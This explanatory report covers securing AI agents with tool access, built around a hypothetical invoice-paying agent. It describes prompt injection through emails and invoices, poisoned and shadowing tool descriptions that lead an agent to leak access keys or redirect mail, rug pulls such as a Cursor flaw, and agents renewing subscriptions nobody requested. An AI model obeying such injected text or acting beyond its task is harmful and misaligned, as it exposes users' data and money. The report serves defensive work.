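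Their case study models a developer who runs a booking platform with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The agent reads customers' emails, and a malicious customer hides instructions in one to obtain other customers' records. The attacker has to manipulate the agent and get the data out. With the default settings, the risk scores 9. Running the agent's shell commands in a container without network access blocks one route for the data, but the score stays at 9 because data can still leave through the email tool, which runs outside the container, and through image links, which the developer's chat program loads automatically. The score falls to 3 only when the developer also restricts who can receive the agent's emails and strips data-carrying links from its replies. The likelihood of manipulation remains high throughout because the agent has to read customers' emails.

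A second tree covers a harm that can occur without an attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent writes a database command that omits the word "unpaid", so it also cancels paid bookings and triggers refunds. Giving the agent a read-only database account reduces the risk score from 6 to 3, but it also prevents the agent from cancelling any bookings. The paper also suggests having a person confirm each change before it takes effect, which would let the agent still cancel bookings. All these scores are the analysts' judgments about a modelled deployment, not measurements of how often the attacks or errors occur.

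### The invoice agent, step by step

A team can combine these methods in a procedure that follows OpenAI's guide in outline:

1. State the authorised task.
2. List the inputs by how far the company trusts whoever wrote them.
3. List the tools, credentials and destinations.
4. Trace each path from an untrusted input to a consequential action.
5. For each path, name an independent control, its owner and a test.
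6. Decide which changes will trigger a new review.

The invoice agent's task is better stated as "pays supplier invoices that match an order approved by a member of staff, and reports to the clerk who asked" than as "handles invoices", which is too vague. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends also deciding early what a system should never do. The invoice agent should never pay an account missing from the vendor record or enter into a contract.

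Among the inputs, the company's own instructions and Dana's request deserve the most trust, and the invoice deserves the least because anyone can send one. The payment tool's description comes from its developer, so it needs a review before anyone relies on it. The vendor record is harder to classify because a supplier may have filled in some of its fields, even though it sits in the company's database. *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026) finds the same problem in a model of an operations agent, where customers wrote some of the fields in an internal database. The team should therefore classify text by its author, wherever the company stores it.

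The agent has four tools, and its destinations are bank accounts and email addresses. Someone should test the credential instead of relying on the design document, since a key issued for `create_payment` might also let its holder add payees. Microsoft warns that a threat model is only useful if it describes the system as it really operates.

Next, the team follows each untrusted input through the system. Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, a law firm's summary of guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, calls this taint tracing. For the invoice agent, one path leads from an altered account number to `create_payment`. Another combines two tools that seem harmless separately. Text on an invoice could make the agent look up a different supplier with `lookup_vendor` and then send that supplier's bank details to a stranger with `send_email`. Stevens observes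 that often nobody owns the chain between tools, even though each tool usually has an owner and an access review.

A team that traces only from untrusted inputs would miss the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example, because the notice that the subscription is about to lapse may be genuine and the agent may infer that renewing it serves the task. Elevation of privilege is the closest STRIDE category, but it fits poorly because the agent uses permissions it already has to do something nobody requested. The team can find such cases by also working backwards from each consequential action and asking what might lead the agent to take it.

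If the renewal costs €400 a year, neither the payment limit nor the daily cap will stop it, and the account number will match the vendor record. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its task and to require independent approval for new commitments. For the invoice agent, the gateway could refuse any payment without an approved purchase order. But the agent could still use `send_email` to tell the supplier, "Please renew for another year", and the supplier might reasonably treat this as an acceptance. Payment controls would not catch this because no money would move at that point. Limiting `send_email` to emails to colleagues would prevent both this commitment and the leak of bank details to a stranger.

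A control is independent if the agent can neither change it nor bypass it through persuasion. OpenAI accepts using a second model to flag doubtful cases, but never as the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically. It also recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. In its example of a coding agent, a code repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent may well follow these instructions, but the repository's rules block unsafe changes, and the agent has no authority to merge its work. A test should therefore check the affected system for damage, because an agent may follow malicious instructions without causing any.

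The owner should be someone who would have to answer for the loss, which is rarely the developer. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 developers of agent products. Thirteen prioritised risks by the consequences for user adoption, and nine by client concerns or current business priorities. One put off addressing the risk of exploiting users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map". These priorities are understandable for someone building a product, but a head of accounts payable would probably rank the risks differently.

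For the last step, OpenAI suggests reviewing an agent again whenever it gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. A higher payment limit would call for a new review, as would an update that lets `lookup_vendor` edit records. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) points out that companies have agents in production without matching threat models, and proposes making threat modelling part of the software release process.

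### Which paths to block first

Tracing usually turns up more paths than a team can deal with at once. Teams traditionally rank them by combining likelihood with impact. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) rates each risk from 1 to 5 on both scales and keeps those that reach a threshold on each. For a hypothetical research agent, this reduces 38 risks to 10, which call for 17 controls. Developers without security training can produce this manageable list using a form.

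The thresholds in that example are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of 3 is excluded. The likelihood scores are also subjective. Khoo and colleagues rate the likelihood of a coding agent deleting a database at 4 out of 5, but describe such failures as relatively rare and hard to reproduce. Another team could read the same description and choose 2. Multiplying impact by likelihood causes a different problem, because an unlikely disaster and a likely nuisance both score 3 on Van hamme and colleagues' scale.

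Microsoft instead prioritizes risks by impact and uses likelihood to choose the response. Rare but severe failures may go to a person, while frequent ones need automated controls. Its main argument is that something that happens once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a global service. This argument is weaker for a single company. An invoice agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a month would take 83 years, on average, to produce a one-in-a-million error. The better reason for a small company to distrust a low likelihood is that attackers adapt. An attacker who finds a way to redirect payments will soon use it again, and one who is blocked will look for another route, as with the email tool in the OpenClaw study.

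Likelihood is still useful. Eight of the nine OpenClaw scenarios have a high impact, so ranking by impact alone may barely separate the risks. A company can also use experience to estimate how often honest mistakes happen, because they involve no adversary. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the probability of at least one harmful action in $T$ steps as $1-(1-h)^T$, where $h$ is the probability at each step. If one call in 10,000 goes badly wrong, the invoice agent has about a 10% chance of a bad call in a month and a 70% chance in a year. By this formula, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the risk, although the paper claims that it more than doubles it. The formula also assumes that steps are independent and equally risky, which is roughly plausible for typing errors but wrong for theft.

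*agent-risk* (2026) uses logged runs to estimate how a change to an agent affects its risk. Before seeing the results, the team declares what counts as a loss and how it will decide whether to approve the change, so that it can't pick whichever definition favours approval. When the log doesn't determine an outcome, the estimate is an interval. The logs come from sandboxed coding tasks and simulated airline customers, so they are better evidence about mistakes than about determined attacks.

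A reasonable compromise is to rank risks by impact and then, among those of similar impact, by how easily someone could trigger them, which is simpler to judge than probability. For instance, anyone can send the company an invoice, but altering a vendor record takes access or a convincing phone call. Measured error rates can help rank risks of accidental harm. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), the head of the business line sets the impact score and the chief risk officer countersigns it, which makes it harder for a project team to understate a risk.

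In the table, the invoice agent's risks appear in roughly that order. The job titles will vary between companies.

| Risk | Control | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes many wrong payments in a short time | A €20,000 daily cap, which only a manager who has seen the list of payees can lift | Attempt five payments of €5,000 in a test system and confirm that the fifth fails | Finance director |
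| An altered invoice sends money to a thief | The gateway refuses any account that differs from the vendor record | Submit an invoice with a wrong account number and confirm in the payment system that no money left | Head of accounts payable |
| The agent emails a supplier's bank details to a stranger | `send_email` delivers only to company addresses | Have the agent write to an outside test address and check the mail server's log | Head of IT security |
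| The agent renews a subscription nobody asked it to renew | The gateway requires an approved purchase order for each payment, and `send_email` cannot reach suppliers | File a renewal notice among the invoices and confirm that neither a payment nor an email went to the supplier | Head of purchasing |

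## Checking tool descriptions before and after approval

The invoice agent's controls assume that `create_payment` is the tool the company reviewed and that the model reads the description the company approved. Tool description validation is the set of checks behind that assumption. A company carries them out before a description first enters the model's context, and repeats some of them whenever the server sends the description again. They can answer four questions:

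1. Does the text carry instructions to the model that have nothing to do with using this tool?
2. Does it come from the source it names?
3. Is it the same text that the company approved?
4. Does the tool behave as described?

A good answer to one question is weak evidence about the others. A description with a genuine signature can still contain hostile instructions written by the signer, and an unchanged description may have been hostile when it was approved. The fourth question is about the tool's software, so reading the description can't answer it.

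### Poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls

The best-known account of attacks through tool descriptions is *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) by the security company Invariant Labs. Tool poisoning, or prompt injection in a tool description, works because the user usually sees only a short summary of the text that the model reads. In the company's test, the description of a tool for adding two numbers contained hidden instructions. The agent in Cursor, a code editor, followed them by opening files that held access keys and passing the contents to the tool as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full argument.

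Shadowing is tool poisoning in which one tool's text changes how the model uses another tool. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent emails and to a malicious server that offered only a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false rule about email, which led the agent to send every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent never had to call the adding tool. In the same way, a currency converter that the accounts department adds for foreign invoices could influence which account `create_payment` pays without being called, so the log would show only calls to trusted tools.

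In both tests, the adding tool's code only returned the sum. A company that reviewed the code but not the description would probably have approved the tool, since the only clue in the code was an argument that the function never used.

A rug pull is a change that makes an approved tool harmful. Invariant Labs used the term for a server that changes a tool's description after the user has accepted it, and compared this to public software packages that turn malicious in a later version. A rug pull can also leave the description unchanged and alter the code or the command that starts the server.

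Cursor had a flaw of this last kind, listed as CVE-2025-54136 in a public catalogue of software flaws. The official record is MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025). Cursor reads a configuration file that lists the servers to start and the command for each. In versions up to 1.2.4, anyone who could edit that file, for instance in a shared code repository, could replace a command after a colleague had approved the entry. Cursor then ran the new command without asking again. Some accounts confuse this flaw with tool poisoning. Zealynx, a security company, describes it as an attacker who controls a server writing directives into its tool descriptions.

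According to Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) in *CVE-2025-54136*, the attack worked because Cursor tied approval to the entry's name, so whatever later appeared under that name was also approved. They reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and on 29 July Cursor released a fix that requires a new approval for any change to an entry, even an added space. Freezing every tool description would not have stopped the attacker's command from running, because the attack didn't involve the descriptions.

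### Registries and signatures

An approved registry is a list of the servers and tools that a company's agents may use. The gateway removes any others before they reach the model. Public directories, by contrast, help people find tools, and a listing there doesn't mean anyone has reviewed the tool. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 20,000 tools in one directory and over 934,000 in another.

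The registry should identify each server by something the company has verified, such as its address. The Model Context Protocol requires tool names to be unique only within one server, so a second server could offer its own `create_payment`. Two servers may also give themselves the same name. The protocol suggests adding a server identifier to each tool name, and if the company chooses that identifier itself, an impostor can't copy it.

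A reviewer should also request the tool list with the agent's credential. The protocol lets a server return different tools depending on the caller's authorisation, so an administrator may see a different list than the agent will.

Signing helps show who published a tool description. The publisher signs the description with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed this exact text. The company still has to know whose key it is. A signature also doesn't protect against a publisher who turns malicious, because the publisher can validly sign the harmful new version too. If the company instead signs the approved text with its own key, any later change by the publisher will fail the check.

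### Scanning the text

Some scanners use fixed rules to flag features such as invisible characters, references to password files or requests to hide something from the user. Others use a model to judge the purpose of a tool description.

The description of `create_payment` shows why this is difficult. It contains the sentence "Use after read_invoice and lookup_vendor", which instructs the model and mentions two other tools. A rule against instructions or against mentioning other tools would reject it, along with many well-written descriptions, since Anthropic urges developers to explain when the model should use a tool. It is more useful to check whether the text asks for anything the tool's job doesn't require. An instruction to look up the vendor before paying would pass this check, but a request to copy Dana's recent emails into the payment reference would not.

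In *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) collected 420 tool descriptions from public examples, documentation and templates, and found wording they considered risky in 24.5% of them. The most common kind was vague language about improving results, followed by phrases that invite the model to include information about the user. These were ordinary published descriptions, so the figure is a better guide to how many a phrase-based scanner would flag than to how many are malicious.

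A model used as a scanner can recognise a harmful request even when the wording is unfamiliar, but it has to read the malicious text to do so, and that text can be written to manipulate the scanner as well as the agent. Hu and colleagues note that text-based detectors are often vulnerable to attackers who adapt their wording. A scanner is therefore more useful for choosing which descriptions a person should read closely than for approving tools on its own.

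### Pinning a description

Pinning means storing a fingerprint of the approved description and comparing it with the fingerprint of every later version. Invariant Labs recommended pinning in its notification. The fingerprint is usually a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns text of any length into 64 hexadecimal characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and there is no known practical way to write a different text with the same hash.

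For `create_payment`, the gateway could combine the server's address with the fields that the Model Context Protocol lists for a tool:

```
pin = SHA-256( canonical form of:
        server address,
        name, title, description,
        inputSchema, outputSchema,
        annotations, icons )
```

The canonical form puts the fields in a fixed order and removes the spaces between them, so a server that only rearranges its output doesn't cause an alarm. Spaces inside the description stay because they are part of the model's input.

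Suppose the payment provider changes one word, so that the description now reads "Use after read_invoice or lookup_vendor". A scanner would probably find nothing wrong with it, but an agent that follows the new text may skip the vendor record and take the account number from the invoice. If the invoice is forged, the payment could then go to the thief. The new description's hash differs from the stored one, so the gateway withholds the description from the model until someone has reviewed it. A hash can't show which word changed, so the gateway should also store the approved text for the reviewer to compare with the new version.

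Until the changed description is reviewed, the gateway can either block the tool or give the model the stored description and let the work continue. Continuing is reasonable for a tool that only looks up exchange rates. It is riskier for `create_payment`, because the server may have changed along with the description. Blocking that tool may delay a payment, but a delay usually costs less than a wrong payment.

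| Change | New hash? | Review needed |
|---|---|---|
| "and" becomes "or" in the description | Yes | Full review, because the agent may skip a step |
| The provider corrects a spelling mistake | Yes | A quick comparison of the two texts |
| The `maximum` rises from 5,000 to 50,000 | Yes | Full review, with a new estimate of the blast radius |
| The tool gains an optional argument called `note` | Yes | Full review, because data could leave through it |
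| The tool has a new icon | Yes | A quick look, in case it imitates another tool |
| The same fields arrive in a different order | No | None |
| The server's code changes but the description does not | No | Full review, but the pin can't trigger it |

For a server that runs on the company's own machines, the pin should also cover the software package, the start command and its arguments. This would have caught the change in the Cursor case. If the provider runs the server, the company can't inspect the code, so it can pin only the description.

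Hash checks can also miss a change when a schema refers to a definition stored at a different address, because the hash of the reference stays the same when someone edits the definition. The Agentic AI Foundation's advice on the July 2026 revision of the protocol recommends against fetching such references automatically over the network. A company can go further and accept only descriptions that contain the complete schema.

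Pinning works badly for a description that includes changing information, such as today's exchange rate, because every update triggers a review. Reviewers would soon start approving changes without reading them. The better solution is for the provider to return the rate in the tool's result, although the company then has to treat it as untrusted input.

### What the protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol leaves most of these checks to the company. A malicious server can change its tool list without sending the expected notice, so the gateway should compare the pins every time it fetches the list. Since the July revision, each list must state how long clients may treat it as fresh, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Storing the list for that long is safe if the gateway has checked it first.

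The protocol is stricter about annotations, which are optional fields describing a tool's behaviour, such as whether it is read-only. Clients must treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) calls this a compromise, because each client still decides how much weight to give an annotation. If a gateway skipped human approval for every tool marked read-only, an attacker could avoid approval by marking a harmful tool as read-only.

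The July list of changes contains nothing about signing or pinning tool descriptions, or reapproving a tool after it changes. A company that wants these controls has to check whether its client or gateway provides them.

### A layered defence

Jamshidi and colleagues measured how well several defences work separately and together. They simulated a company assistant with six tools, including corporate mail, a calendar and a reader for protected files. Each tool had a harmless description and a subtly manipulated one, for example with an added clause that encouraged the model to include information about employees. Three models, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5, chose among the tools in more than 1,800 runs.

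| Defence | Unsafe tool calls | Legitimate calls refused |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 36% | 7% |
| Signed descriptions | 29% | 9% |
| Fixed rules at run time | 27% | 14% |
| A second model that vets the tool's use | 22% | 19% |
| Full combination | 15% | 22% |

The second model was the most effective single defence, but it also refused the most legitimate calls. The table may understate its rate of false denials, which another part of the paper puts at 28%. With all the defences combined, an accounts department that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a month would have about 220 of them refused, and roughly one attack in seven would still succeed.

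Surprisingly, 15% of the rug pull trials ended in an unsafe call even with all the defences on, although an effective integrity check should reject every description that has changed since approval. Perhaps the changed descriptions had valid signatures, as they would if the publisher had turned malicious. In that case, a pin held by the company would have stopped them.

A company could probably reduce the false denials by using the second model to check only new or changed tool descriptions, with a person resolving the doubtful cases. In the experiment, the model checked the user's request, the chosen tool and the description together on each use, so the same mistake could delay one invoice after another. With the change, a mistake would require only one review, and pinning would then keep the approved text in place. However, the model would no longer receive the user's request, so a separate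 check on each call would have to catch misuse that depends on it.

The attacks were synthetic and each run involved a single choice of tool, so the comparison between defences is more informative than the exact percentages. Those could be quite different for an agent that processes an invoice in several steps.

### Why a clean description is not enough

Suppose the description of `create_payment` contains nothing hostile, comes from the right provider and matches its pin. The tool could still be harmful, because its code may do things the description doesn't mention. An attacker who controls the code has good reason to keep the description innocent.

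A tool can also cause harm when its developer is honest. `read_invoice` may do exactly what its description promises and still return an invoice that contains a prompt injection, so an accurate description doesn't show that a tool is safe. Hidden instructions in a description are much stronger evidence that a tool is unsafe, and the company should reject such a tool even if its code is harmless, as the adding tool's was.

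In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested how much a tool's description reveals about it. They used 16 tools, eight harmless and eight malicious. The malicious ones were real open-source tools, altered but with their original functions and descriptions intact. One still answered database queries but also sent the records to an outside address. A fixed rule that checks only the description can't distinguish such a tool from the original, so it must accept both or reject both.

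The system, ToolGuardian, gathers evidence at four levels, each added to the ones before:

- The first level uses the description and other documentation from the developer.
- The second records the tool's requests to the operating system, which show whether it opens files, uses the network or starts other programs.
- The third runs the tool with sample inputs and imitation services, and records what data it reads, changes or sends.
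- The fourth analyses the source code to find behaviour that didn't occur in the test runs.

ToolGuardian turns this evidence into simple facts, such as "this tool can run shell commands". It then applies rules written in Answer Set Programming, a method in which a solver works out what follows from a set of facts and rules. For example, a rule might reject any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. The rules can reject a tool or admit it with restrictions, with a warning or freely.

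| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% | 0.56 |
| With operating system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% | 0.77 |
| With test runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% | 0.86 |
| With source code analysis | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% | 0.82 |

The rules did no better than chance when they used only tool descriptions. The F1 score combines precision, the share of rejected tools that were malicious, with recall, the share of malicious tools that the rules rejected. At the third level, precision was 1 and recall was 0.75, so F1 was 2 × 1 × 0.75 / (1 + 0.75), or about 0.86.

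Source code analysis caught one more malicious tool but also led the rules to reject two harmless ones. One of these was a terminal controller, which has a legitimate need to run programs. Its abilities are dangerous, but the source code couldn't show whether a company had a good reason to want them. The sample is small, however, and the fall in accuracy from 88% to 81% reflects a drop from 14 correct decisions to 13.

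The scores also leave out a drawback, because they don't distinguish tools admitted with restrictions from those admitted without them. At the third level, the rules restricted all eight harmless tools and admitted the remaining two malicious tools with a restriction or a warning. A company that followed these decisions would have ten tools in use, two of them malicious, and would depend on the restrictions to prevent harm.

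Ravindran and Deochake gave the same facts to a conventional program that calculates risk scores and to a language model, gpt-oss-120b. At the third level, all three methods had the same accuracy and F1 score. With source code analysis, the scoring program rejected all eight malicious tools and five of the harmless ones. With descriptions alone, the language model issued warnings but rejected nothing. In this test, better evidence generally made more difference than the method of judging it. The logical rules still have a practical advantage because they give the same answer every time and an auditor can read them.

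A second experiment tested decisions about tools already in use. It had 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with a sequence of actions. In one sequence, an agent queries a database and then updates a GitHub project. Each tool is acceptable on its own, but the sequence would send database records to an outside service, so ToolGuardian blocks it.

All three methods decided all 20 scenarios correctly. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score mainly shows that the rules work as intended. The results with some rules removed are more informative. Without the rules about combinations, the scoring program still judged each individual call correctly but allowed four harmful sequences. With more rules removed, it decided only 12 of the 20 scenarios correctly. Without explicit rules in its instructions, the language model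 decided 15 correctly, wrongly denied four and allowed one harmful action.

### Scanning the code

Few companies will build a system like ToolGuardian, but they can use existing code scanners. Hu and colleagues tested six of these on a much larger collection of tools. They had AI models write 1,300 malicious tools and inserted malicious code into 5,727 real ones. For comparison, they included another 4,846 real tools from 1,147 code repositories and treated these tools as harmless. The malicious tools showed 13 kinds of behaviour, including sending files to an attacker, searching for credentials and deleting data.

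VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, raised no false alarms but missed at least 98% of each kind of malicious tool, probably because antivirus programs rely heavily on recognising known malware and this code was new. Cisco's scanner, designed for agent tools, flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless repositories. Among the altered real tools, it caught at least 80% of those that sent data to an attacker but missed 90% of those that searched for credentials.

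Hu and colleagues also tried a combined scanner that flags a tool if any of the six individual scanners does. It caught about 92% of the altered tools, but it also flagged about two thirds of the harmless repositories. Its overall accuracy of 81% was the highest in the test, but about 86% of the items were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored about 86%.

In practice, malicious tools are probably much rarer. Two of the researchers read the code and descriptions of 200 supposedly harmless tools that the combined scanner had flagged, and found nothing explicitly malicious. If they missed nothing, probably fewer than 1.5% of such flagged tools are malicious. Hu and colleagues also cite another 2026 study that found few malicious tools in circulation. These findings cover malicious tools in general, and the share with poisoned descriptions could be different. They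 also provide little evidence about attackers who build a tool to target one company.

When malicious tools are rare, a scanner that catches fewer of them can be more useful if it raises far fewer false alarms. Suppose a company considers 1,000 tools, ten of them malicious. At roughly the rates in the study, the combined scanner would catch nine but also flag about 650 harmless tools. Cisco's scanner would catch about four and raise about six false alarms. One reviewer could properly investigate all ten of Cisco's alerts, but would probably stop reading after the first few dozen of the combined scanner's 659.

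That still leaves six malicious tools undetected, so a company shouldn't rely on a scanner for tools that can move money or read customer records. The invoice agent has four tools, few enough to test individually. The team can run each one with invented invoices and record every file it opens and every address it contacts. If the provider hosts `create_payment`, the team can't observe the server this way but can still make small test payments and check that the account, amount and number of payments in the bank's records match the agent's calls.

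## Establishing who is calling

A payment tool that works exactly as described will still pay a thief who calls it with valid credentials, so the payment server has to establish who is calling. Identifying the caller for invoice 4417 as "the invoice agent" is correct but not specific enough. An auditor also needs to know who asked for the payment, and an engineer needs to know which copy of the agent made the call to shut down a compromised copy and leave the others running.

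### Five answers to one question

| Who is calling? | In the example | Why the company needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The person who asked | Dana | To check that she may order payments, and to ask her about this one later |
| The agent | The invoice agent | To disable it everywhere if it turns out to be faulty |
| The running program | One process on one server | To cut off a compromised copy without stopping the rest |
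| The task | Paying invoice 4417 | To notice a payment that belongs to no task |
| The client | The harness that connects to the payment server | To block a harness with a known flaw |

In a small deployment, the agent and the client may share one identifier. OpenAI treats most of these as parts of a single agent identity and adds a bill of materials, which lists the agent's software components.

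The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, also counts at least five identities in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), but one of them is the context in which the model works. The foundation points out that two agents can run the same model under different system prompts and behave quite differently, yet existing identity frameworks cannot represent the difference. If someone rewrote the invoice agent's system prompt, most systems would still treat the agent as the same one.

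### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693), an internet standard, defines two ways an agent working for Dana can appear to other systems. Under impersonation, the payment server can't distinguish the agent's requests from Dana's, so the log would show "Dana paid Norvik". Under delegation, Dana gives the agent a limited part of her authority and both remain identifiable, so the log would show "the invoice agent, acting for Dana, paid Norvik".

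A company could limit impersonation by letting the agent act as an employee, Dana, for only one minute and one payment. But if the payment turned out to be wrong, nobody could tell from a log of impersonated requests whether Dana or the agent made it, and Dana couldn't prove that she didn't.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest design lets the agent use Dana's own login. Every existing system accepts it, and the agent can't open anything Dana couldn't open herself. The design also needs no new infrastructure, which matters because identity teams often get days rather than months to connect an agent, according to the OpenID Foundation.

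Sharing a person's login with an agent causes problems when something goes wrong. Members of the foundation's working group report that private equity firms have AI assistants reading email and SharePoint files under a partner's credentials, and that insurers have agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs attribute all of this work to the partner or adjuster. Software that detects stolen accounts also becomes less reliable, because it depends on each login belonging to one person with fairly steady habits. And the company can't lock out the agent without locking out Dana, who probably uses the same login for systems unrelated to invoices.

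A service account is a login that belongs to software rather than to a person. If the invoice agent has its own, the log distinguishes the agent's actions from Dana's, and the agent can work at night or after she leaves the company. Almost all systems support such accounts. But the payment server no longer receives evidence of who asked for a payment. The account needs enough authority for every clerk the agent serves, so a colleague without payment rights may be able to make payments by using the agent as a confused deputy. The harness can record the colleague's name in its own log, but the payment server can't verify it. If several programs share the account, the log doesn't show which program made a payment.

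With delegation, the agent has its own identity and receives authority from Dana for her task. The payment server can check both sets of permissions, and the company can end the agent's access without affecting Dana's. The OpenID Foundation calls separate identities for agents its most important recommendation. Delegation requires a login system that can issue delegated credentials and a payment server that can interpret them, but many older systems don't support such credentials.

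Delegation also assumes that the agent acts for one person. The foundation gives the example of an agent in a chat channel with twelve members who have different permissions, and current frameworks provide no way to specify whose permissions apply. The company could limit the agent to what all twelve are allowed to do, but that might be very little. It could instead have the agent act only for the member who made the request, but the other eleven might then read an answer they have no right to see.

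Delegation is worth the extra effort for an agent that moves money. A service account is enough for an agent that answers questions from the staff handbook, because everyone who can ask it questions is already allowed to read the handbook.

### How the agent proves which program it is

Before Dana can delegate anything to the invoice agent, the agent needs a way to prove its own identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs access to other systems. Many companies already identify workloads with SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. SPIFFE gives each workload an identifier unique within a trust domain, roughly the set of systems that rely on the same issuer of credentials. The invoice agent's identifier might be `spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent`.

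Anyone can type that identifier, so the agent also needs a credential that proves it. It gets one in five steps:

1. The agent's process starts on a company server.
2. A provisioning service collects evidence about the process, such as where it runs and which software it contains.
3. The service compares the evidence with the company's rules for that identifier.
4. If the evidence satisfies the rules, the service issues a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a new pair of cryptographic keys.
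5. The service replaces the credential before it expires.

When the agent connects to another system, each side can present a certificate and prove that it holds the matching private key, a procedure called mutual TLS. Nobody has to choose, store or change a password for the agent. Many company networks have proxies that end one encrypted connection and open another, so the agent's proof doesn't reach the system beyond the proxy. The agent then has to sign each message.

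Kasselman and colleagues reject fixed API keys as proof of an agent's identity, because such keys usually stay valid for a long time and work for anyone who copies them. They also require companies to keep all credentials away from the model, since a prompt injection can't make a model reveal a key it never received. But companies can't always avoid API keys. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation noted that most model providers still required them for direct access to their models, so some companies run a gateway just to keep those keys away from their agents.

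The evidence in step 2 can include the agent's configuration, so a company could refuse a credential to an invoice agent whose system prompt differs from the approved one. This would partly solve the problem of agents that differ only in their prompts. However, a check at start-up cannot cover what the agent reads later, such as the text of invoice 4417.

### From Dana's request to a five-minute token

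OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. An authorisation server, often part of the company's login system, issues an access token, which the program presents to the service it is calling. Three fields limit what a token can do. The scope lists the permitted kinds of action, the audience names the service that should accept the token, and the expiry sets when the token stops working.

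Dana logs in, preferably with a passkey, and approves the agent's access. The harness receives a token that identifies her and trades it for one that only the payment server should accept. This step is called token exchange. Leaving out the fields that give each token's type, the harness sends the authorisation server this request:

```
grant_type    = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
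subject_token = (Dana's token)
actor_token   = (the invoice agent's own token)
resource      = https://payments.company.example
scope         = payments:create
```

RFC 8693 makes `actor_token` optional, but a request without one can only produce impersonation. The harness should also authenticate itself with the agent's credential, because otherwise anyone who stole Dana's token could exchange it for other tokens. The authorisation server then decides whether the invoice agent may act for Dana. Her token can contain a `may_act` field that names the agent she has authorised.

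If the server agrees, it issues a signed token. For a request at 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, the contents might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent" },
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "iat": 1796119200,
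  "exp": 1796119500,
  "jti": "tok-58213",
  "task": "invoice-4417",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(fingerprint of the agent's public key)" }
}
```

The subject, `sub`, is Dana, and the actor, `act`, is the invoice agent. The issue and expiry times, `iat` and `exp`, are in seconds since the start of 1970 and are 300 seconds apart. With the token's serial number, `jti`, the company can find the token's log entries without storing the token itself in the log. The company added the `task` field, which isn't part of the standard, so that an auditor can connect the payment to Dana's request.

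Before it pays, the payment server makes seven checks:

1. The token's signature matches the public key of the authorisation server named in `iss`.
2. The address in `aud` is the payment server's own.
3. The time in `exp` has not passed.
4. The `scope` covers the creation of payments.
5. The caller has signed the request with the private key that matches the fingerprint in `cnf`.
6. Company policy allows Dana to order payments and the invoice agent to make them for her.
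7. The server has not already handled this same signed request.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the audience check mandatory. A client must name the intended server whenever it requests a token, and the server must reject any token not issued for it.

The scope in this token permits payments in general, and none of the token's fields makes the payment server limit the agent to Norvik or to €3,200.

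### Stolen tokens and revocation

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A thief who finds one in a log file can use it until it expires. Proof of possession, the fifth check above, prevents this because the thief has the token but not the agent's private key. It doesn't help against an attacker who controls the agent's process and can have it sign requests, even if special hardware prevents anyone from copying the key.

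A short lifetime limits the damage a stolen token can do. The OpenID Foundation recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes. Members of its group have seen companies store agent tokens that last four months, about 35,000 times as long as the token for Dana's request.

The company may also need to revoke (cancel) a token before it expires. Token exchange makes this harder because it creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company disables Dana's login at 10:01, the payment token still works until 10:05, unless the payment server checks each token with the authorisation server or receives a notice of the change. At one payment a minute, a hijacked agent could reach its daily cap in those four minutes.

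Kasselman and colleagues suggest sending such notices through the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, and say services must not rely on a stored decision after receiving one. OpenAI adds that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way, and that stopping a task may leave its tokens valid. Anyone who discovers a hijacked agent therefore has to both revoke its credentials and stop its tasks.

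### Forwarded tokens, sub-agents, schedules and replays

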